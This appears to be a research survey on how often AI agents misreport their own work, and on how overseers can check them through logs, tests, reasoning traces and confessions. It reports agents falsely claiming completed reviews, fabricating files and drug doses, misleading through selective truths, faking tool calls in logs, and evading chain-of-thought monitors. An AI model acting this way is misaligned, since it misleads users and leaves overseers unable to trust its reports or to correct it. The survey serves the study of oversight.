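Auditors can be captured too, meaning they come to serve the people they inspect. This happened in Gujarat's original system and could happen at the engineering colleges. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the recheckers might start to collude with the auditors.

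### Four things a check needs

All of these checks depend on independence, access to raw records, a penalty the principal can use, and enough of her attention. The checks differ in which of the four is hardest to secure.

| Check | Independence | Raw records | Usable penalty | Principal's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that the plant pays for (Gujarat, old system) | Weak, because the plant can hire someone more lenient | Auditors can take samples but may not bother | Severe on paper, but the regulator needs believable readings | Wasted if the reports are unreliable |
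| Random assignment with rechecks (Gujarat, new system) | Strong unless auditors and recheckers collude | Fresh samples from the same places | Lower pay, or possible loss of work | Someone must compare two sets of readings |
| Certain government audits (Indonesia) | Fairly good | Receipts and the finished road | Mostly embarrassment or lost votes | An inspection and a public meeting for every village |
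| Automatic monitors (China) | Good if local officials can't alter the readings | The instrument produces them | Has to come from somewhere else | Little each day, plus maintenance |
| A second reporter | Good if his source and interests differ from the agent's | He needs his own access | Loss of trust or future work | She must compare the reports and ask how each person knows |

A checker's independence depends on who can hire, pay and dismiss him, and on his own habits and loyalties. The man who surveyed the Gordon estates in Antigua in 1824 did not manage them, but he was an attorney himself. The same concern about independence arises when companies choose the outside evaluators for their AI systems.

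An independent checker who sees only the agent's summary can do little more than look for contradictions. The Indonesian auditors could see that a receipt was missing, but they needed sample holes to tell how much rock was missing. Good records also don't help much if agents face no consequences when their reports turn out to be false.

Audits depend on the principal's attention, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the audit budget. Before the reform in Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use, so it gave them little more than a formal review. Industry representatives then went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed them up. They lost, but the complaint was fair. The regulator had little reason to read measurements that might have been made up, but ignoring them left auditors with little reason to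 measure carefully.

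## How often do AI agents misreport their own work?

AI agents sometimes report work they have not done, much as some pollution auditors in Gujarat wrote down readings they had probably never taken. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. In laboratory tests, the rate ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count as misreporting.

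### The log and the final report

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model reads the task and writes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, such as the file's contents or an error message. The model reads the result and writes its next request. When it has no more requests, it writes a final report for the user. The execution log holds every request and result in order.

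Suppose the importer asks an AI agent to read forty delivery certificates and list the shipments that arrived broken. The log shows which certificates the agent opened. The report may be a single line, "I reviewed all forty certificates and found two breakages." She delegated the job to avoid reading the certificates, so she is unlikely to read an even longer log. Yang and colleagues describe programmers who likewise hand over a task and come back to a report. If another AI agent continues the work later, it may also have to rely on what the first one wrote.

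The freight agent in Porto leaves no such log, so the importer has to telephone the shops to check his account. With an AI agent, researchers can compare the report with the log directly. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, built their definition of upward deception on this comparison, borrowing the idea from research on human subordinates. Let g be the user's goal, R the final report and τ the log. Φ is 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Upward deception occurs when

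Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, this means the report implies success and the log shows failure. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 for both the report and the log, so it has not deceived anyone. The definition covers honest mistakes, because it doesn't require intent. It leaves out an agent that does the job properly but falsely claims to have double-checked it.

### Broken tools and missing files

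Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and arranged for something to go wrong in each. The instructions never encouraged the agent to lie. Another model, GPT-5, judged the agent's final response. It read the response along with the task and the relevant document, then answered simple questions, such as whether the agent had mentioned that it could not open the file.

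| What went wrong | What the judge counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information needed | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76% | 55%, 90% |
| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was in the same folder | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 2.5%, 90% |
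| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | Did not report the failure | 72% | 30%, 97.5% |
| | Fabricated the file | 22% | 5%, 42.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failure | 61% | 0%, 82.5% |
| | Fabricated the file | 45% | 0%, 70% |

The judge treated a made-up file as honest if the file or the reply contained any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, often wrote such files but labelled them, so it scored zero when the requested file did not exist. Other agents saved invented medical records or policy reports under the requested filename and then analysed them as if they were real. In one log, a search for a drug's dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

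The instructions caused some of the misreporting. Many tasks required a fixed answer format, such as choosing one of several options, and an agent that replied "I could not open the file" would have broken that rule. Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the models that had misreported most. The share of runs in which the agent hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A user who needs a fixed format could reduce the conflict by adding "could not complete" to the options.

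Telling the agents to report anything unusual and not to guess also lowered the rates for the same three models, from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. Kimi K2 still hid the problem in half of its runs, despite the explicit instruction to report it.

Agents more often left the failed download out of their reports when it was the first of two jobs. Removing the second job cut DeepSeek's omission rate from 90% to 70% and Kimi's from 90% to 76%, but GLM's hardly changed. Agents fabricated files at least as often without the second job.

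Developers have since replaced all 11 models, so these percentages describe agents of 2025.

### Reviews with unread files

Agents might hide failures only when they can't do what the user asked. To test this, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 newer models jobs they could finish and tools that worked. The agents had to review a set of files, for example by auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and report what they had covered. Each model could take in all the files at once.

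The scoring was lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the log. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In another 28% it did not mention the gap, and in only 20% did it admit it.

The models misled in different ways. When its reviews were incomplete, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage 74% of the time and did not mention the gap 2% of the time. For Grok 4.6, the figures were 10% and 66%. A test that counted only false statements would have ranked Grok as the most honest of the 12 models, although three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

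Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had at least told the user that something might be missing.

Some agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, which makes the reporting chain longer. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate in this way, more reviews covered every file. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100%, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap.

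These rates come from only five sets of files. Smyth and colleagues made the sets large and complex partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates for everyday reviews may well be lower.

### When a false report would pay

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents misreport more when they have something to gain. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, with the same facts, tools and required work in both. The neutral version contains only routine requirements, while the other adds pressure (a penalty to avoid), an incentive (a reward to gain), an opportunity (weak checking) or a conflict between goals. In one example of pressure, an editor warns the agent that missing the deadline means failure and possible replacement.

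They ran nine models on both versions, with Claude Fable 5 as judge. The averages below are unweighted.

| Kind of task | Misled in the neutral version | Misled in the other version | Lowest and highest in the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | 27% (GLM 5.3 Flash), 81% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% | 11% (GLM 5.3 Flash), 68% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
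| Long jobs in which the facts change | 31% | 87% | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 99.6% (Grok 4.5) |

On the long jobs, Grok 4.5 misled in 3% of the neutral runs and in nearly all the others. A company that tested only the neutral version would have ranked it among the most honest models. In the tool-use tasks, eight of the nine models misled most often when given incentives, and seven misled least often under pressure.

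Adding more inducements sometimes reduced deception. In tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 5 misled in 59% of runs with an incentive alone and in 19% with all four conditions together, while its refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the added conditions made the invitation to deceive more obvious.

The high rates for the second version are open to doubt because they combine two problems, misleading the principal and helping the principal mislead others. In one example of conflict, a department requires the agent to keep an assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complies may be doing what its principal seems to want, as Prendergast's yes men do, but it misleads whoever reads the assessment later. The increases are still large enough to show that a good score in a calm setting is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a tense one.

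### Misleading with true statements

*TRILEMMA* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office in which AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told friends in private messages that they won't work with Bob because he has harassed women, but one of them has to. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep private matters private, while the agent running the discussion keeps asking for reasons. To keep Alice away from Bob, her agent can invent a reason, reveal the real one or decline to explain. It can also give in and accept the job with Bob.

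Taraz and colleagues ran seven models whose reasoning they could read. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 misled their colleagues. Of these, 41 made a false claim, such as that Alice was very well prepared for the other job. The other 66 used true statements, presenting a genuine consideration as if it were the real reason. Rogers and colleagues found the same tactic, called paltering, among human negotiators. A check for false statements would miss these 66 agents, more than half of those that misled their colleagues.

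Agents given stronger confidentiality instructions were less likely to reveal the secret but more likely to deceive someone. The share that revealed it fell from 71% with no such instruction to 1% with the strongest version, while the share that deceived nobody fell from 38% to 21%. Adding an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf made little difference to the rates of false claims or misdirection.

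Alice's agent misleads her colleagues, not Alice, so its behavior is not upward deception. In one run, an agent noticed that it had posted something false, left it there because it was useful, and told only Alice. Still, the experiment shows that agents can mislead by choosing which facts to share, even when no one tells them to mislead. A user would find this hard to spot in a report written for her. All the results come from a single scenario, and Taraz and colleagues warn against applying the rates to other settings.

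### What developers have disclosed

AI developers release many of their models with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known faults. Smyth and colleagues describe several recent ones. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

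After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for honestly admitting failure. Guo and colleagues think that similar work on GPT-5 explains its good results with missing files. But in tests by Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 94% of the cases where they left a review incomplete. It seems that the training on impossible tasks did not carry over to tasks that are possible but long and tedious.

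In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

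Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing complex tasks, so a more capable agent is not necessarily a more reliable reporter. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. None of these articles gives a rate, so they can't show how much worse the model was.

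### Reports from real work

Yang and colleagues drew their 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of programming sessions between developers and AI agents. They took at most one report from each session and compared its claims with the session log up to that point. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

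Most of those agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. A third added four notes to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time, though a tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

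In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, 23% of which involved inaccurate self-reporting. That is about 3,600 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Objections of all kinds became less frequent over time, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them.

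*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, gives a much lower figure. It found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 sessions.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim in a report | 37% of reports |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreporting that the developer noticed and challenged | At most 18% of sessions |
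| Transluce | Severe misrepresentation of success | Around 2% of sessions |

These results are compatible because they count different things. A wrong total in a list of notes counts in the first row, but it would count in the second only if the developer objected, and it would hardly count as severe. The second figure also leaves out every misreport that users didn't notice, since they couldn't have objected to it.

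The three studies also share a data source, SWE-chat, which *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* combined with Transluce's own coding sessions. Tang and colleagues say SWE-chat's logs come from developers who chose to share them, and nearly 95% of the responses they annotated came from Claude models. The figures may not hold for other models, and they cover only programming. An importer who uses an agent to read certificates has no test suite to run afterwards, so she might notice fewer errors than a programmer would.

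### How far the tests predict ordinary use

Tests with broken tools measure how often an agent hides a failure once it has failed. A user also needs to know how often it fails:

share of reports that hide a failure = share of tasks that fail × share of failures hidden

Guo's agents hid 62.5% of their failures when files were unreadable. If an agent's tools break in 4% of its tasks and it hides failures at that rate, 2.5% of its reports are misleading for this reason. In the file reviews, 68% of runs were incomplete and 80% of those misled the user, or 55% of all runs. Agents hid a fairly similar share of failures in both cases, but misleading reports were much more common in the file reviews because agents failed far more often there than in the 4% example.

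Tests that use broken tools can also make agents look better than they are, because most of the faults that Yang and colleagues found did not involve a failed tool. For example, the agent that uploaded its changes to the wrong place had received no error message that it could conceal.

Even the share of failures that agents hide varies widely with the task. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined two existing sets of tests. In one, agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures when only they could act, but in only 3% of failures in a telecoms setting where the customer could act too. In the other, coding agents that gave an explicit verdict on their own work claimed success in 76% of their failures. An average across such settings would not help a user estimate the rate in her own.

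The choice of judge matters as well. Xu and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with a panel of human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. Advani's AI judges did far worse: given one run with a false claim of success and one without, the best judge in the first set of tests would pick out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success, and a simple program that counted words outperformed them.

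The two results need not conflict, because the judges had different jobs. Xu's judge had the facts of each task and compared them with the agent's report. Guo's judge had an even easier job, since it only had to check whether the agent mentioned a known fault. Advani's judges had to work out for themselves whether the task had succeeded.

Misreporting is harder to measure in field studies. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in real reports, it caught 60% of those that human annotators had marked, and 87% when given guidance on what to look for. AI judges can also report faults that aren't there. Tang and colleagues used one model to find episodes, then ran a second check that rejected nearly half of them for lack of evidence. A rate from an AI judge is more trustworthy when the researchers planted the fault themselves or people have checked a sample of the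 judge's verdicts.

### Why agents misreport

Guo and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to produce answers that look helpful and complete, and that models keep doing this when they lack the necessary information. Smyth and colleagues explain how training could have this effect. Developers score agents' attempts and reinforce whatever scores well. If the grader sees only the final report, or reads the log carelessly, a false claim of success can score as well as real success.

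Suppose a grader gives 10 points to a report that claims a full review, 6 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to a false claim that it catches (the numbers are invented). The grader checks the log in a share q of cases and catches any false claim when it does. A false claim then earns 10 × (1 − q) points on average, which is more than an honest admission earns when q is below 40%. Training on these scores can therefore produce false reports even if nobody wants them.

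Smyth and colleagues also offer a second explanation, in which the grader makes no mistakes. If every training task is easy, agents always finish the work they report, so training never separates finishing a job from saying it is finished. The difference shows only later, when a job is long enough that finishing it takes much more effort than saying it is done. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and they did not test whether training causes overclaiming at all. The best support for the first explanation is OpenAI's own account of o3, in which the company blames graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

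Rewards for passing tests create a similar problem in programming. Guo and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution can satisfy both, so an agent that passes the tests has taken a shortcut. The shortcut isn't itself a false report, but an agent that then tells the user all tests pass is being misleading, even though the statement is true.

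If a grader reads an agent's log, the agent gains less from a false report but may have a reason to falsify the log. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them expected a scorer to inspect their logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs, according to Smyth and colleagues.

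Guo and colleagues also blame weak failure signals. An error message reaches the model as one more line of text, and the model may treat it as a minor glitch. This probably explains some cases, particularly in long tasks, but it doesn't explain why an agent read "Dose found: None" and then supplied a dose.

### Whether to call it deception

Researchers disagree about whether to call this misreporting "deception". Some definitions of deception require intent. Taraz and colleagues use one that doesn't, under which an agent deceives if it systematically tries to make someone believe something false. Smyth and colleagues prefer the term "overclaiming", and Yang and colleagues prefer "unfaithful reporting". Neither group's definition requires intent.

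Direct evidence about intent comes mainly from the reasoning that some models write before they act. In the office experiment, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of the 20 then argued the doubt away, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. A person who did this might count as a liar or as self-deceived. A model is harder to judge because its written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

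Agents' reporting errors also seem to lean towards overstating success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the logs. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. Nine is a small number, and a report that admits failure gives a checker less to contradict. Still, if the errors were random, some agents should have reported failure after succeeding.

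The importer can respond to this pattern as she would to a freight agent whose mistakes always favour him. The comparison holds even if her AI agent doesn't want anything, because training that rewarded apparent success would push its errors in the same direction. She has more reason to check a report that it read all forty certificates than a report that it read only thirty.

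## What can overseers learn about an AI agent beyond its own report?

An importer who doubts her AI agent's report can read the execution log, test the finished work or read the reasoning the model wrote while working. She can also ask the agent to confess its mistakes, or have a second AI read the log. Each of these can reveal errors that the report leaves out, but extra evidence can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved display of an agent's steps. Reviewers missed the error in 11 of 24 cases with each display, but they were more confident in their mistaken verdicts with the new one.

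### Reading the log

An AI agent's logs can take a long time to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system in which five AI agents divide up a task. The agents were asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, they exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

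The importer can sometimes check her agent's work without reading everything. To find out whether it opened all forty certificates, she can use a short program to list the files it opened and compare them with the forty. Smyth and colleagues found unread files in much the same way. But this works only because she knows the total and what to look for. When an agent searches the web, the log lists the sites it visited but not any better ones it never found. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

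She also needs to know where each line of the log came from. Ordinary software produces some lines, but the model writes others to describe what it has just done, and these can be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a running commentary with screenshots. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the commentary, the agent had added all three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

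An agent might also write lines that look like the software's, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they faked tool calls during the attack on Hugging Face. The safest log is therefore kept by the software that carries out the agent's requests, in a place where the agent can't write to it.

### What reviewers read and miss

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes. When participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

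Many participants looked mainly at the final result, and some opened the log only if something seemed odd. This saves time and catches absurd answers, but it misses plausible guesses, such as a guess at a child's ticket price. Others had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished job. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little except the process, which can be sensible even when the agent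 copies down the wrong price.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that linked the checklist to the log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages they report.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
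|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people accepted two more correct answers. Among people who caught an error, the new display cut the time they took from 271 seconds to 230.

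The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. But participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors.

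In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The importer would make the same mistake if she reread ten certificates that her agent had listed as fine, found no errors and concluded that it had read all forty. Participants were about equally confident in every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal, so their confidence was no guide to which tasks needed a closer look.

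People probably look less closely outside the laboratory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews research in which software developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, and engineers paid less attention as a task went on. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another worried that close supervision would turn a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

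The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated live monitoring as optional and reviewed the work afterwards, which was reasonable because they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Twelve of them worked for the same company, and the study doesn't show whether the same habits would be enough for a job that runs all night. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people who rarely find a mistake stop expecting one.

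### Testing the finished work

A principal can skip the log and check the result, as a programmer does by running tests. Passi and Singh watched this go wrong at a computational biology laboratory that was evaluating AI agents on ordinary research tasks. (Their fieldwork was for Data & Society, a research organisation.)

In one task, an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, so at first the scientists thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had measured one fly and used that fly's data for the whole group.

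Suppose five flies move at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per second (invented figures). Their average speed is 10, but an agent that measures only the third fly also gets 10. An overseer who tests only the final number can't tell which method the agent used. In the next video the third fly might be the slowest, and the same shortcut would give the wrong answer. Like the freight agent who vouched for crates he never inspected, this agent reported something true without having grounds for it.

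Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, could check the data quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines rose together, something had gone wrong before the labelling began.

But a subtler error might not show up in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo's check was useful because it took seconds and didn't rely on the agent's account, but he had to know which errors it would miss.

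### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. The importer might learn from it why her agent skipped ten certificates, which she couldn't learn from a list of opened files. But the model writes this text itself, so researchers have tested whether it is faithful, meaning that it includes what influenced the model's answer.

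In a typical test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice and add a hint the second time, such as a note that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 39%.

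Other work was more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length described such cues much more reliably than other models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that these models were generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with openly available weights, most of them newer, and they acknowledged the hints between 40% and 90% of the time. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87% of cases, but in their final answers in only 29%. A principal who reads the reasoning may therefore learn a good deal that the agent leaves out of its report. However, the rates depend on how the cases are marked. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases,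 the results differed by up to 13 percentage points.

An AI's reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) described using a second AI to read models' reasoning and flag misconduct, such as cheating on programming tests. The models often stated their plans openly, in phrases like "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued but the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. Similarly, if the importer fines her clerk for every mistake he admits, he may start hiding them.

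That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions warned that this source of evidence "may be fragile" (reported in Crouse 2025, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*). Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in The Stack, *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*). OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

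A model that misbehaves less isn't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But it also found that such models could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading this monitoring in some tests.

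OpenAI has studied why reasoning became less transparent between GPT-5 and Astra. One reason, according to Inc. Russia's account of the research, is that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the intermediate steps. Training methods, model design and efforts to save computing power have also contributed. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, but it takes more computing power to run.

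Astra has drawn particular criticism for using looped Transformers, which repeat some of their internal calculations, so a model can do more work without putting it into words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, less by Astra itself than by the possibility that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

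Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered the inquiry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Ordinary users may already see less of an agent's reasoning than he did. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that the reasoning an agent displays is not necessarily the full text, and in 2025 OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it.

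### Asking for a confession

A principal can also ask the agent what it did wrong. Training normally discourages an honest answer, because a model that admits to a shortcut may lose the reward that the shortcut earned. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this conflict.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second answer, called a confession, after its main one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. One grader scores the main answer in the usual way. Another scores the confession only for honesty, and neither score affects the other.

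Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model earns 10 points if its main answer passes and 5 if its confession is honest. A model that cheats, passes and confesses gets all 15 points. If it denies cheating, it keeps the 10 but risks losing the 5, so it gains nothing by lying. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where a culprit can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he gained from the offence.

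A human employer could not safely copy this. If the importer paid her freight agent for admitting to careless packing and also let him keep his bonus, he might pack carelessly to have something to admit. OpenAI avoids this problem by using the reward for the confession to train only the confession.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

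Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess must be higher. If it broke instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess about 9% of the violations. If it broke them in only a tenth, it failed to confess 44%.

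OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions can remove a reason to hide a known fault, but they can't reveal an error the model hasn't noticed, such as when it wrongly believes it has read all forty certificates.

OpenAI also tried a weak grader that the model could fool. Over training, the model cheated more in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account, with evidence, is usually easier to write than a consistent false one. This is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own small experiments, which the company calls a proof of concept.

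Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) later examined what happens when training does not reward admissions, in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*. They took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. In each puzzle, the model had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They repeated the training 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the model's random choices.

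The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they reported between 26% and 90% of their failures. This difference in reporting could also arise late in training. In the most extreme case, ten copies trained further from the same halfway point reported between 11% and 88% of their failures.

A user who tested only how many puzzles these models solved could not tell them apart, but how far she should trust an answer that comes without a warning depends heavily on which model gave it. Suppose two models each solve 40 puzzles out of 100 and never flag a correct answer as a failure. One flags 26% of its 60 wrong answers, which leaves about 44 unflagged, so only 47% of its unflagged answers are right. The other flags 90%, which leaves six unflagged, so 87% of its unflagged answers are right.

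Feng and colleagues traced the instability to how loosely the training specified the behaviour. They trained the model on examples that used the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to use it. After further training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI did, might make them more consistent, though the experiment did not test confessions. Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed, but this made the small model worse at the puzzles.

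Their main results come from models far smaller than commercial ones, and when they tested larger models, puzzle-solving also varied more. But better models aren't always better at admitting problems. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

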